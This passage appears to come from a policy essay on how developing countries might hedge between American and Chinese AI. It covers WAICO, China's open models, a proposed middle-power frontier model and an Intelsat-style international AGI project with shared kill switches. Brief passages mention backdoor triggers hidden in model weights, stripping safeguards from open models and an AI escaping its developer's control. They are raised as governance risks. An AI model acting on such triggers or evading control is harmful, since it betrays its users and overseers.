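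Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed, signing on 31 July, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records. By November there were 38 founding members, and China became the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation was still preparing to start full operations. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, which suggests that a country can join China's group without leaving America's, at least for now.

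The agreement creates only a decision-making Council and a Secretariat, with no inspectorate or court. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, nevertheless thinks WAICO could produce binding rules, in the form of principles and guidelines, without a new treaty. He also expects the United Nations would find it hard to ignore such rules in its own talks on AI. If he is right, members that arrive early with draft rules could have influence well beyond WAICO.

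How much influence members have depends on how the Council reaches decisions and who pays for the Secretariat. The official announcements from Xinhua and in RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by a grouping of post-Soviet communications authorities, explain neither. A finance ministry should settle these points before ratification. Small states could in principle outvote China under majority voting, while a consensus rule would give every member a veto, including Lesotho and China. If the host country provides most of the funding, the Secretariat will probably work on what the host wants, whatever the voting rule.

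The organisation's work has little to do with AGI. The RCC lists its functions as harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source development. None of these limits how powerful a system may become or obliges anyone to share one. Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* reproduces a summary in which Kazakhstan's government says that the organisation deals only with civilian AI, so a military AGI project would fall outside its remit. In his speech, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to make AI safer, but the speech does not bind any government, including China's.

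Membership still looks worthwhile for a country that wants help with AI in farming or hospitals, provided the fees are low and members can decline standards they dislike. It gives a health minister in Zambia, for example, people to call, but it does not protect the country from an American or Chinese AGI.

### Training places and a shared cloud

China's most concrete promise is 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries over five years. Shared equally among the more than 130 countries of the Global South, that is about 38 places each, or seven or eight a year. The pledge is tiny as mass education, given that Pakistan's own AI training programme aims to reach a million people. But 38 well-trained engineers could make a real difference to a small government that has nobody able to check what a foreign supplier has installed. The benefit depends on how many of the places are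 year-long courses rather than three-day seminars, since the pledge covers both.

Beijing also plans centres for applying AI with the African Union, the Arab League, the South-East Asian group ASEAN and BRICS, a club of large emerging economies. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi in September 2026, Xi added an open-source proposal that included a shared cloud platform. The platform may be the most useful part of the offer for countries that cannot afford servers for a model like K3. But whoever operates a cloud can suspend an account, so a country that uses an open model only through a Chinese-run cloud loses the main advantage of an open model. The proposal would be far more valuable if some of the servers were in member countries and under their control.

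### Why Chinese companies give their models away

How long Chinese companies will keep releasing open models depends on why they release them. Kotasthane and colleagues find five reasons, which they think reinforce one another.

The first is that Chinese models are cheap to make. Companies build on one another's public releases, design their models to use less computing power, and allegedly use distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. The White House's science adviser accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and Moonshot's K3 has reportedly identified itself as Claude. The study also cites DeepSeek's claim that it trained R1 for $294,000. That is far below the study's own estimate of $200 million for a frontier open model today, so low cost probably explains less than it used to. If the accusation is true, the quality of future Chinese releases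 also depends partly on whether American companies can stop the distillation.

The other reasons are more strategic. A good free model brings China prestige and makes it harder for OpenAI or Anthropic to charge high prices. China's state banks hold household savings that cannot easily leave the country, which gives the government cheap capital to invest in technology. Free models also create demand for things China sells, such as solar panels and cloud services. Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 34 per cent in a year, in large part because developers who had adopted Qwen for free then paid Alibaba to run it.

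The Takshashila study rejects some observers' simpler explanation, that Chinese companies release models for customers to run themselves because American export controls leave the companies without enough chips to serve them. If that were true, the companies with the fewest chips would be the most open, yet Alibaba has the largest cloud business in China and releases more open models than anyone.

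Luong sees an industrial strategy with two loops. In the digital loop, people around the world use and improve Chinese models, which attracts more users. In the physical loop, Chinese factories, warehouses and robots use the models and generate data, which makes the next models better at industrial work. The weights are public, but the factory data stay in China. Luong writes for a commission whose job is to look for Chinese threats to the United States, and she leaves open whether China chose this strategy or was pushed into it. Her argument should still concern Bangladesh or Vietnam more than the United States. A country that hopes to grow by making clothes or electronics could receive free models from China and lose export orders to Chinese factories that use them better.

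None of this makes the models less useful. A supplier that profits from giving something away is in some ways more dependable than a charitable one, because it has something to lose by stopping. But the profit may run out. Kotasthane and colleagues name three points at which Beijing could change course: when a few companies dominate the Chinese market, when foreign users can no longer easily leave, and when models have become so cheap that giving them away brings no further benefit. They expect restrictions from about late 2028, perhaps delayed releases abroad or limits on access to the most capable models. They base that forecast on a diagram of causes and effects, so the date deserves only modest confidence, though Chinese agencies have reportedly already discussed limiting foreign downloads.

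A government can protect itself cheaply against such a change by storing copies of the models. K3 is expensive to run, but it takes up only a few terabytes, which fit on a disk that costs a few hundred dollars. A national library or university could keep the best open models, their licences and the software needed to run them, and update the collection every few months. Even a country with no suitable servers today would then have models to run once it acquired them.

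### Standards, censorship and hidden instructions

A free model can still make a country dependent on China through the technology and standards that surround it. *China's AI wave*, a column in Pakistan's Dawn, notes that countries that bought 5G networks and surveillance equipment under China's Digital Silk Road came to rely on Chinese companies. It expects WAICO, of which Pakistan is a founding member, to promote standards that suit state-dominated AI, and advises Pakistan to work out its own priorities before it is swept up in China's AI expansion.

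Common standards can make it easier for members to switch suppliers. WAICO could, for example, agree on a format for medical records that any company could use. But if the format worked properly only on Alibaba's cloud, leaving would become expensive. Members should insist on standards that any company can use, and test each one by moving a real service from a Chinese system to another supplier's system before adopting it nationally.

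Censorship is a more direct problem. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models often refuse or deflect questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen killings of 1989. This matters much less in software that sorts tax returns than in a schoolbook or a news service, and a government that censors its own press may see it as an advantage. Further training can remove many of the refusals, but a slant in the answers the model does give is harder to notice. A ministry of education would do well to have its own historians test a model before pupils use it.

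Much of the security risk depends on where the model runs. A Chinese app sends its users' questions to the company's servers, while a downloaded model on a machine with no outside connection sends nothing. But nobody can yet inspect trillions of parameters and rule out a hidden instruction, such as one to write faulty code when a certain phrase appears, and the missing training data make the search harder. The same doubt applies to American models, which a foreign government usually cannot inspect at all. The sensible response is to keep any foreign model away from passwords, weapons and payment systems unless a person checks what it does.

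The weak safeguards that American testers found in DeepSeek's models are harder to dismiss. Anyone who downloads an open model can strip out its safeguards, and an armed group in the Sahel can download it as easily as a hospital can. Nobody can recall the model after that. The benefits of today's models to poor countries probably outweigh this danger, but that could change with a model able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon.

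### No promise covers AGI

The most serious weakness in the case for China is that China is offering today's AI. Xi's promise to help the Global South with AI is not a promise to provide AGI. Chinese officials speak of "general AI", which Luong explains as AI with broad abilities that serves aims such as higher factory output, without the comparison to human thinking that "AGI" implies.

A company with a leading model might not release it openly. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, said in March 2024, before his company released open models, that opening a leading model "would very likely be irrational" for its owner, and that laggards were the ones who might do it. By August 2025 he described Moonshot's openness as a mixture of belief and market strategy. The investor Kai-Fu Lee says that Chinese companies share their models because they cannot win with closed ones. Liang Wenfeng, who runs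 DeepSeek, disagrees and calls open source more a matter of culture than of commerce. He may well mean it, but if DeepSeek built an AGI, the Chinese government would surely have a say in what happened to the weights.

If China's government believes its official position on AI safety, it is also very unlikely to put an AGI on the internet for anyone to copy and modify. According to Chatham House, Beijing wants AI to stay under human control and opposes an AGI that trains itself into something nobody can direct, and in China human control effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. The government would have good reason to withhold an AGI, since a dangerous one that nobody could recall would threaten developing countries as much as China.

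Suppose China restricts its best models in 2028 and somebody builds AGI in 2031. A country that had downloaded and stored open models would still have decent software for its clinics and tax offices, which would spare it the worst of a sudden cut-off. But its exporters would be competing with foreign firms that used AGI, and its government would have to negotiate for access with whoever owned the AGI.

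## The case for depending on neither superpower

People who advise a country to depend on neither Washington nor Beijing propose three different plans. Some recommend hedging, which means keeping working ties with both superpowers so that neither can cut the country off completely. Others hope for parity, expecting two evenly matched superpowers to restrain each other. The most ambitious want countries outside the two superpowers to build a frontier model of their own.

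The plans differ in price. Hedging takes staff time and some extra software, while a joint frontier model would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Parity is free, but a small country can do almost nothing to bring it about.

### Buying from both

Chatham House describes a hedging state as one that picks AI products from several foreign suppliers and builds its own only where it most needs independence. Much of hedging is staying able to switch suppliers. For example, a tax office might use an American model to answer taxpayers' letters. If its programmers build the system around that company's tools and file formats, they will have to rewrite it to change supplier. They can instead put a thin layer of their own software between the tax system and the model, which makes switching closer to changing a setting.

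The office should also keep its records, its instructions to the model and a few hundred test letters on its own machines. Once or twice a year, it can run the letters through a Chinese model and an open-weight model stored in the country, then count the wrong answers to estimate how much accuracy it would lose in a sudden switch. Chatham House also suggests a reserve fund and agreements with alternative suppliers, negotiated in advance.

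All this takes skilled people. Chatham House warns that a country can become locked in without noticing, as staff learn one company's system and data pile up in that company's formats. It also warns that buying from everybody may make them all suspicious. It thinks hedging suits states like Singapore and Japan. A poor country can still manage a small version if it covers only the few services it cannot do without, such as payments, tax and health records, and accepts dependence for the rest.

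Japan is an odd model for this. The mixture Chatham House describes there consists of Nvidia chips, American cloud services, Japanese telecoms companies and Japanese-language models, with no Chinese supplier. A country without a company like SoftBank cannot copy that. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that even Japan remains exposed to American export rules, because Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and factories, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

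Hedging works best when a country quarrels with only one superpower. If each superpower had a 10 per cent chance of cutting the country off in a given year, and the two decisions were independent, the country would lose access to both in only one year in a hundred. But the decisions could easily be connected. A war over Taiwan might lead both governments to restrict exports, and so might a model that both considered too dangerous to sell. The country would then have only its stored open-weight model, which would be out of date.

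Anton Leicht, a Carnegie Endowment fellow who writes about AI and middle powers, argued in his 2025 essay *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* that whether countries can keep hedging depends on what the superpowers think AI is for. If the superpowers treat AI like oil, they will sell it to anyone who can pay, and a country with a decent source of income can deal with both. If they treat it like a weapon, they will share the best systems only with a trusted circle, and every other country must choose a patron and prove useful and secure enough to be admitted.

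He thinks the hardest case is a mixed one, in which Washington restricts its best models while Beijing sells freely. A country might take the cheap Chinese offer and learn later that access to the restricted American systems determines who can compete. He expects low-income countries to have particularly little leverage. His argument implies that a hedge will protect a country well while AI is an ordinary product but badly once it resembles a weapon, as AGI probably would.

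### Kazakhstan's two memberships

Kazakhstan has carried hedging further than any other country. It joined Pax Silica in Washington in June 2026 and signed the founding agreement of WAICO, China's AI organisation, in Shanghai three weeks later. In October it was the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories that also belonged to WAICO, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. It also signed the 2026 call for control of frontier models, as did Kenya, which is in WAICO but not Pax Silica. Kazakhstan is an upper-middle-income country with oil and uranium, and Kassenova (2026), in *Kazakhstan*, calls it a "lightweight" by the usual measures of power.

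Kazakhstan's government hopes the United States will provide investment, technology transfer and help with making semiconductors and batteries and processing minerals. It is also planning courses with Stanford University. In return it offers critical minerals and a trade route across the Caspian, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative*. Much of this is still only hoped for, and the most tangible gain may be a large order for Nvidia's B300 chips, which the Kazakh company Freedom Holding announced in October when Nvidia's chief executive visited.

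China borders Kazakhstan, is one of its leading trading partners and offers countries without advanced technology of their own broader access to Chinese systems, according to The Times of Central Asia. WAICO also gives Kazakhstan some standing. At the July conference in Shanghai, President Tokayev sat beside Xi and spoke second, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN Secretary-General. This standing does not give Kazakhstan influence over the rules, but Washington has offered it nothing similar.

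In August, the United States came close to forcing countries to choose between its AI alliance and China's. Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed the American declaration on AI in June. According to Brookings, the draft calls Pax Silica a commitment that a country cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* quotes another line: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The letter had reportedly not been sent. bne IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reported that later that month Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, another WAICO signatory that wants closer ties with Washington, were openly disparaging the idea. In November,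 the headline of a commentary in The Astana Times, Kemelova's *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), still referred to both partnerships.

Kazakhstan is more likely to face a real choice over chips than over a letter about memberships. UNN's *Kazakhstan strengthens cooperation in the AI sector with Russia* reports that in late November Tokayev told President Putin that the Russian companies Sberbank and Yandex could count on Kazakhstan's full support. American sanctions have stopped Russia from importing the Nvidia chips it needs, and a new Russian decree lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. American officials therefore have reason to ask who will use the B300s, and they could block further chip sales if they disliked the answer.

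What Kazakhstan would lose depends on what Washington demanded. Leaving WAICO would annoy Beijing, but Kazakhstan would lose little technology because the organisation has barely started work. Removing Chinese equipment would be far more expensive, and replacing the cables and data centres would take years. ANKASAM's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Multi-Vector Policy in Central Asia* finds that the region's balanced diplomacy has not yet produced balance in technology, and that Chinese investment and infrastructure still dominate.

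Kazakhstan can also resist pressure better than most countries because the United States wants its minerals. Lesotho signed the WAICO agreement too, but an American official would have little to lose by telling it to choose a side. A small country that wants to hedge is probably safer doing so quietly, through its ministries' purchases, than by collecting memberships that attract pressure.

### Would an even race make small countries safer?

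*Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, from the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, disagrees with most people outside the superpowers, who see the rivalry as a danger. It starts from the fact that Africa's development depends on a stable world. It estimates that China is seven months behind the United States in AI, a difference of 2.7 per cent in model performance, and treats this as rough parity.

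The argument relies on the history of nuclear weapons. The United States used them only when no other country had any. Once the Soviet Union caught up, each side knew that attacking the other would lead to its own destruction. The danger shook both governments, and they then negotiated treaties and inspections. ISS Africa concludes that parity is "likely a prerequisite" for governing AI, because no global rules will work unless both superpowers accept them.

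A government with a huge lead has little reason to accept limits, and one that is far behind will see them as a way to keep it there. When neither expects to win easily, both might prefer to have limits.

But the nuclear history supports a weaker conclusion. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Both sides held back because each could still do the other terrible harm, so deterrence worked without parity. The arms race also continued after the two sides reached parity, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s, long after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Moreover, a warhead is launched only if someone decides to launch it, so deterrence can work by restraining governments. It would not restrain an AI system that had escaped its developer's control.

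The opposing view is that a close rival makes each side hurry. ISS Africa itself provides evidence for this, reporting that Washington temporarily blocked exports of Anthropic's Mythos model because of the danger, then relented for fear of losing its narrow lead over China. American companies have used the same fear to argue against regulation for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind China. If parity made governments more willing to accept rules, Trump would probably have sounded more interested in them in Shenzhen.

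Parity therefore looks better for a developing country as a customer than as a potential victim of an accident. The two superpowers compete for its business, but both are also hurrying and taking risks that could harm it. Parity might help bring about rules, though ISS Africa itself fears that effective ones may come only after a major crisis. A foreign ministry can reasonably cite the current parity as a reason to negotiate now, before one side pulls ahead.

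ISS Africa also wants to end the release of powerful open-weight models, because nobody can switch them off and terrorists could adapt them. It prefers systems whose owner has a kill switch. This is a serious safety argument, but it conflicts with hedging, because the owner would be an American or Chinese company. A government that accepts the argument for the most dangerous models should at least ask for something in exchange, such as a guarantee of continued service.

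### A frontier model for $500 billion

After Washington's June order against foreign users, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, because it could not check nationality in real time. Leicht (2026) concluded in *The Moonshot* that same month that America's allies could lose the best AI as a side effect of American domestic politics. If frontier AI decides economic and military strength and Washington is that unreliable, a country that wants to be certain of having a frontier model has to own one. He proposed that allied democracies build one together.

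He proposes the European Union, Canada and Australia as core members. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have a standing invitation, although he doubts they would risk their ties with Washington, and Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand could co-operate. Members would irrevocably commit most of their money at the start, because the United States would try to buy them off one at a time. The project would run like an American AI company, with highly paid founders free to make technical decisions. A senior official from each country would handle relations with its government.

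Leicht estimates that the project would cost about $500 billion over four years. He reasons that it would need roughly as much computing power as one leading American developer is scheduled to build, since it would serve fewer customers at first but have more research to catch up on. His separate estimates add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion.

| What the money buys | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
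| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, with data centres drawing 5–6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to keep voters on side, such as energy subsidies and payments to host regions | $80 billion |
| Founders, researchers and engineers | $65 billion |
| Existing AI companies and their staff | $25 billion |
| Rented computers and government supercomputers for the early work | $25 billion |
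| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

These figures are guesses, and Leicht admits that he is no expert on chips, which account for more than half of the total. Some of the smaller figures also look wrong. He allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but over four years that comes to less than $5 billion. The total still indicates that the price is in the hundreds of billions of dollars rather than the tens. It covers only the cost of reaching the frontier. He thinks a first frontier system would help for about three months before the project needed customers and revenue to keep up.

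Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that every six months of delay would add at least another $100 billion. A later start means competing for scarcer chips against companies that are further ahead.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that mid-sized economies could produce frontier models in the next few years by combining the computing capacity they have, plan or could soon obtain. But it concedes that they would probably need much more investment to keep pace afterwards.

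### Why not build something slightly worse?

The obvious way to save money is to build a fast follower, a developer that stays a few months behind the best. Leicht's interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested presenting it to Washington as a friendly project that would stop China from having the world's best open model. Leicht expected the Americans to dislike it for two reasons. If the follower stayed four months behind and released all its models openly, the United States would have four months to prepare its defences before every terrorist group had the same capability. American companies would also have only four months to sell each new model before a free one undercut it.

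He thinks a fast follower would fail its owners anyway. If Washington restricts access to its best models, a follower cannot study or copy them, and having the second-best models will not protect anyone. If Washington keeps selling them, buying them is cheaper than building alternatives.

That dilemma is less convincing for Bangladesh than for Europe, because Bangladesh is not trying to match American power. It needs a good model that nobody can take away, and an open one from a group of democracies would give it an alternative to renting American models or downloading Chinese ones. Leicht accepts that fast followers weaken American developers' leverage a little and that governments should encourage them where ordinary economic policy can do so. The project he rejects as a half measure might help poor countries more than the one he proposes, as long as open release stays safe enough to allow.

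A full frontier project would face harsher pressure. The United States could refuse to supply chips and cut off the coding agents that now do much of the work in AI companies. It could also retaliate with tariffs or by withholding intelligence. Leicht proposes countering this by threatening to cut off supplies that Nvidia and the American AI industry need, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and, if East Asian countries join, memory chips. He hopes Nvidia would then lobby Washington on the project's behalf, and that American officials would not take the project seriously until it was too late. The plan is fragile because it depends on those officials underestimating it, and Leicht does not expect anyone to carry it out. He would rather see allies contribute to an American-led supply chain in return for access, and would turn to the joint model only if that failed and governments had the will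 to build it.

### Adopting, specialising and sharing

Four months before *The Moonshot*, Leicht had given middle powers very different advice. In *The Race Worth Winning*, published in February 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Leicht and Ball tell them to stop competing to build frontier AI and compete to use it instead. They advise governments to secure lasting access to imported models, rebuild public services around them, and find a role in the AI economy that others need. They also advise governments to prepare to support citizens as income moves from workers to owners of capital, and from countries that use AI to countries that build it.

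This is much closer to what a developing country can afford. But the paper contrasts middle powers with the "least developed nations" because middle powers have working economies and bureaucracies, and so "something to transform". That distinction is too sharp. A health ministry with few doctors may gain more from a competent medical model than one with many, if it has electricity, usable records and someone to act on the advice. The poorest states need to pay for those first.

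Chatham House offers two further routes. A country can specialise, as the Netherlands has with ASML's chipmaking machines and Taiwan with TSMC's chip factories, until others cannot easily do without it. It recommends that countries concentrate on one or two fields and gain the power to block foreign takeovers, citing Britain's loss of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for over $500 million. But it is hard to know which niche will matter in the 2030s, and a poor country that spends its whole technology budget on the wrong one cannot try again for years.

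Countries can also share, by buying computing power together, agreeing on common purchasing rules and running joint research. Chatham House thinks this works best among states that face common threats, trust one another and can enforce what they agree. Five governments that each spend $20 million a year on AI would together spend $100 million. That would give them little leverage over a company with $50 billion in revenue, but it could pay for a shared team of engineers and some servers that none of the five could justify alone. Of the routes other than alignment, this one probably carries over best to poor countries.

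Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", which combines sharing with a limited form of building. Countries would pool whatever needs scale, such as large training runs and computing centres, while each controlled its own applications. The plan would focus on hospitals, power grids, ports and similar systems, where a buyer may care more about who controls the machine than about the price. Governments would promise to buy the results, so that companies had customers before they invested. This too would cost several hundred billion dollars, and Brookings expects American pressure through chip licences, cloud contracts and security ties. It also notes that the draft State Department letter never names China, so a ban on "duplicative" initiatives could apply to a club of American allies.

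In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes forming the coalition without building the model. The members would pool the supplies that America needs and use them to bargain for access. If the coalition collapsed, its members would find out before spending $500 billion. That order is sensible, but most of the supplies belong to rich countries.

### Member, customer or outsider

No developing country is on Leicht's list of members. He would let other middle powers contribute money in return for guaranteed access at a level below the members', without full voting rights. India or Brazil might consider that, but one per cent of the budget is $5 billion, and for that price either should want more than a promise of access. Most African governments could not pay that much. They would be ordinary customers, or would have no access at all if the members decided the model was too dangerous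 to export.

The Brookings plan is more open to other countries. It lists India as a possible later member and would give participants rights to shared computers and technology in proportion to what they contribute, counting energy, data and market access as well as money. Kenya or Vietnam could offer some of those. But countries with the least to contribute would still get the least, and neither plan resembles Intelsat, the satellite consortium that some people take as a model for sharing AGI more widely.

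A bloc of middle powers deserves somewhat more trust than a superpower not to cut off a customer overnight, if several governments in the project must agree first. The project would also need foreign buyers, and Leicht expects reliability to be its selling point against the Americans and the Chinese. But his proposal limits voting rights so that the project can decide quickly, and the more the project succeeded, the less it would need any particular customer.

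The members' past conduct is not very reassuring either. In March 2021, Italy used EU export rules to block 250,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine bound for Australia. Both the EU and Australia are in Leicht's core group. If Europe treated a rich partner that way during a vaccine shortage, Malawi should not expect better treatment.

A bloc might be no safer than the superpowers, because it would be a third developer racing to catch up, with $500 billion at stake and a political deadline. A developing country with something to offer the project could ask in return for outside inspectors to have access to the project's most capable systems, and for copies of its safer models to run on the country's own machines.

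## A jointly owned AGI project and shared benefits

A country can benefit in two ways from an AGI it did not build. It can own part of the organisation that builds the system, which normally brings a vote and a share of the profits, or it can receive benefits from that organisation, such as cheap access, computers or cash. The difference matters mainly in a dispute. An owner can object before the decision and perhaps go to court afterwards, whereas a recipient can only complain after the benefits stop.

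Countries can also hold a weaker form of ownership, a share that pays income but carries no vote, which is roughly what one detailed plan for a joint AGI project offers most poor countries. The plan copies Intelsat, an international organisation that had a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade.

### How Intelsat shared a satellite network

Intelsat began as American foreign policy. In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man into space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. He accepted two of their suggestions, a moon landing and a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. The United States wanted to reach developing countries before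 the Soviet Union did, to keep them from turning communist and to draw them away from their former colonial rulers.

Washington also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private satellite network first. Most of AT&T's traffic ran between the United States and Europe, and it was working on satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to track them. Washington pushed instead for geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Equator and work with simpler ground stations. Poor countries had no part in that choice, but it made connecting much cheaper for them.

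The Americans kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations, expecting them to demand one vote per country. The United States, several European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the first agreement in August 1964. Members contributed capital and paid for their use of the network. In return they received satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to the network's inventions and technical data, and the right to run their own ground stations.

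Votes depended on use, which the founders at first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States also got credit for long-distance domestic calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam, and started with 60.1 per cent of the votes. New members diluted the founders' shares, but the agreement capped the newcomers' combined votes at 17 per cent and guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 per cent.

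The allies still had some influence. On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes, so at least some Europeans had to agree. On budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it for ever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

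A new agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American share at 40 per cent, however much the country used the system, and added an assembly in which each country had one vote. The American company that had managed the network gave up that job by 1979. The United States had expected to lose influence this way and had accepted it in exchange for early control, which it used to settle the choice of satellite.

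Poorer members gained most from a rule that Intelsat had to charge every country the same price for the same service. When competition forced prices down in rich countries, they fell in poor ones too. The rule worked as a subsidy that no donor had to renew each year, but it depended on rich members staying. Regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables took away much of Intelsat's business, and once the Cold War was over the United States had less reason to court developing countries. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

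Intelsat is good evidence that a superpower will share ownership of a strategic technology when it wants something in return. Developing countries had something to offer in the 1960s because each country had one vote in the international body that allocated radio frequencies, and nobody could put a ground station in Kenya without Kenya's consent. Running an AGI in a Texan data centre requires neither their votes nor their consent. Forethought points out that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because of Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories, but this gives bargaining power to the Netherlands and Taiwan rather than to countries like Kenya.

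### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a design based on this history and includes a draft treaty. The note presents the design as a work in progress whose details are almost certainly wrong, but those details are still useful because a poor country can only judge such a plan by its numbers.

The project would have nine founders. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make Chinese membership more likely, but could join later. The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Other countries, companies and individuals could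 buy a further 23 per cent in stages. All countries "in good standing" would receive the last 10 per cent free.

Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10^27 computing operations, ten times California's threshold for a frontier model, and lets the project grant exceptions. The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise attempt. The resulting monopoly might be temporary, but Forethought wants it to give the project more time. With no rival close behind, the project could stop for a few months if a system behaved strangely.

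A developing country would benefit from such a pause as much as anyone, since a loss of control would harm it just as much. But the bigger training runs would also bring AGI sooner. Forethought would gladly accept this in exchange for the ability to stop and start. A country that exports garments might not, if the plan cut its time to prepare from ten years to six.

The founders would also guard against one another, and above all against the United States. Half the computing power would be on American soil and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a piece. Unlocking the weights would take two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, so the Americans could not simply take a finished AGI and dismiss their partners.

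Forethought adds "if technically feasible", and some doubt is reasonable because a model has to be unlocked to run. A government that seized the machines while they were running might get a working copy unless the chips prevented it. No developing country would hold a piece of the weights or a switch. Asking for a tenth piece for Brazil or the African Union would be modest, since the founders could still unlock the model without it.

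### Good standing

A country outside the project stays in good standing if it verifiably refrains from training models above the limit without permission and does not commit cyberattacks or other aggression against members. Most developing countries would give up nothing by promising this, because they could not train such a model anyway. In return they would receive their free share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

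A country that lost its good standing would lose all of this, and the members would shut it out of AI-related trade. That would be painful today, and once AGI did much of the world's work, it could amount to exclusion from most trade. The members would decide who was in good standing, so a non-member could be judged without having a vote.

Another drawback is that only members could buy advanced chips, which the draft treaty describes as Nvidia's H100 or better. A non-member that had stored open-weight models in case it was cut off might then be unable to replace the servers that run the larger ones. It could avoid this by buying a small stake to become a member, or by buying the servers before the treaty took effect.

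### What a poor country would own

The project would divide half of the free 10 per cent equally among countries and the other half according to population. Suppose that all 193 members of the United Nations are in good standing and that the world has 8.2 billion people. From the equal half, Malawi would receive 5 per cent divided by 193, or 0.026 per cent of the project. Its 22 million people are about 0.27 per cent of humanity, so it would receive another 0.013 per cent from the population half. Malawi would own 0.039 per cent in total.

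The payout would depend on the profits, which nobody can forecast. For illustration, the table assumes that the project distributes $1 trillion a year.

| Country | Population (rounded) | Share of the project | Income a year | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | 0.026% | $259 million | $26,000 |
| Malawi | 22 million | 0.039% | $393 million | $18 |
| Bangladesh | 174 million | 0.13% | $1.3 billion | $8 |
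| India | 1.45 billion | 0.91% | $9.1 billion | $6 |

Tuvaluans would each receive a large sum. Malawi's $393 million is roughly 3 per cent of its current GDP, enough to matter in a budget but not enough to replace many lost jobs. At $10 trillion a year, each Malawian's share would be about $180, and at $100 billion it would be less than $2. Dividing the whole reserve by population would treat people more equally, and India and Bangladesh would have good reason to ask for it.

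Malawi would receive income but have little or no say in decisions. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, so a country that received only free shares would apparently have no vote. If Malawi bought a small stake and could then vote all its shares, it would have about one vote in 2,500. A seat on the board requires more than 1 per cent of the investment, so even India's free share would not get it a seat. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue, and 1 per cent of that is $10 billion, close to Malawi's annual GDP.

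Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or choosing what values to build into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The founders together hold 67 per cent, just over two-thirds, so they could pass anything they all agreed on, even if other countries held the remaining 33 per cent and all voted against it.

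The free shares would matter if the founders disagreed. The eight smaller founders hold just under 2 per cent each on average, and if one of them dissented, the remaining founders would have about 65 per cent and need outside votes. If the roughly 130 countries of the Global South, with perhaps 5.5 billion people, could pool their free shares and vote them, they would have between 6 and 7 per cent, more than three times the average small founder's holding. The right to vote the free shares as a bloc is worth more to a foreign ministry than a slightly larger payment.

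Companies may buy shares but not vote, which could change this calculation. If they and private investors bought all of the 23 per cent on sale, the American 52 per cent would be 67.5 per cent of the remaining votes. If the two-thirds threshold were measured against those votes, the United States could reach it alone, and only the need for the founders' separate consent would constrain it. The draft treaty's voting clause omits that requirement, and negotiators of an actual treaty should restore it.

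### A club of rich democracies

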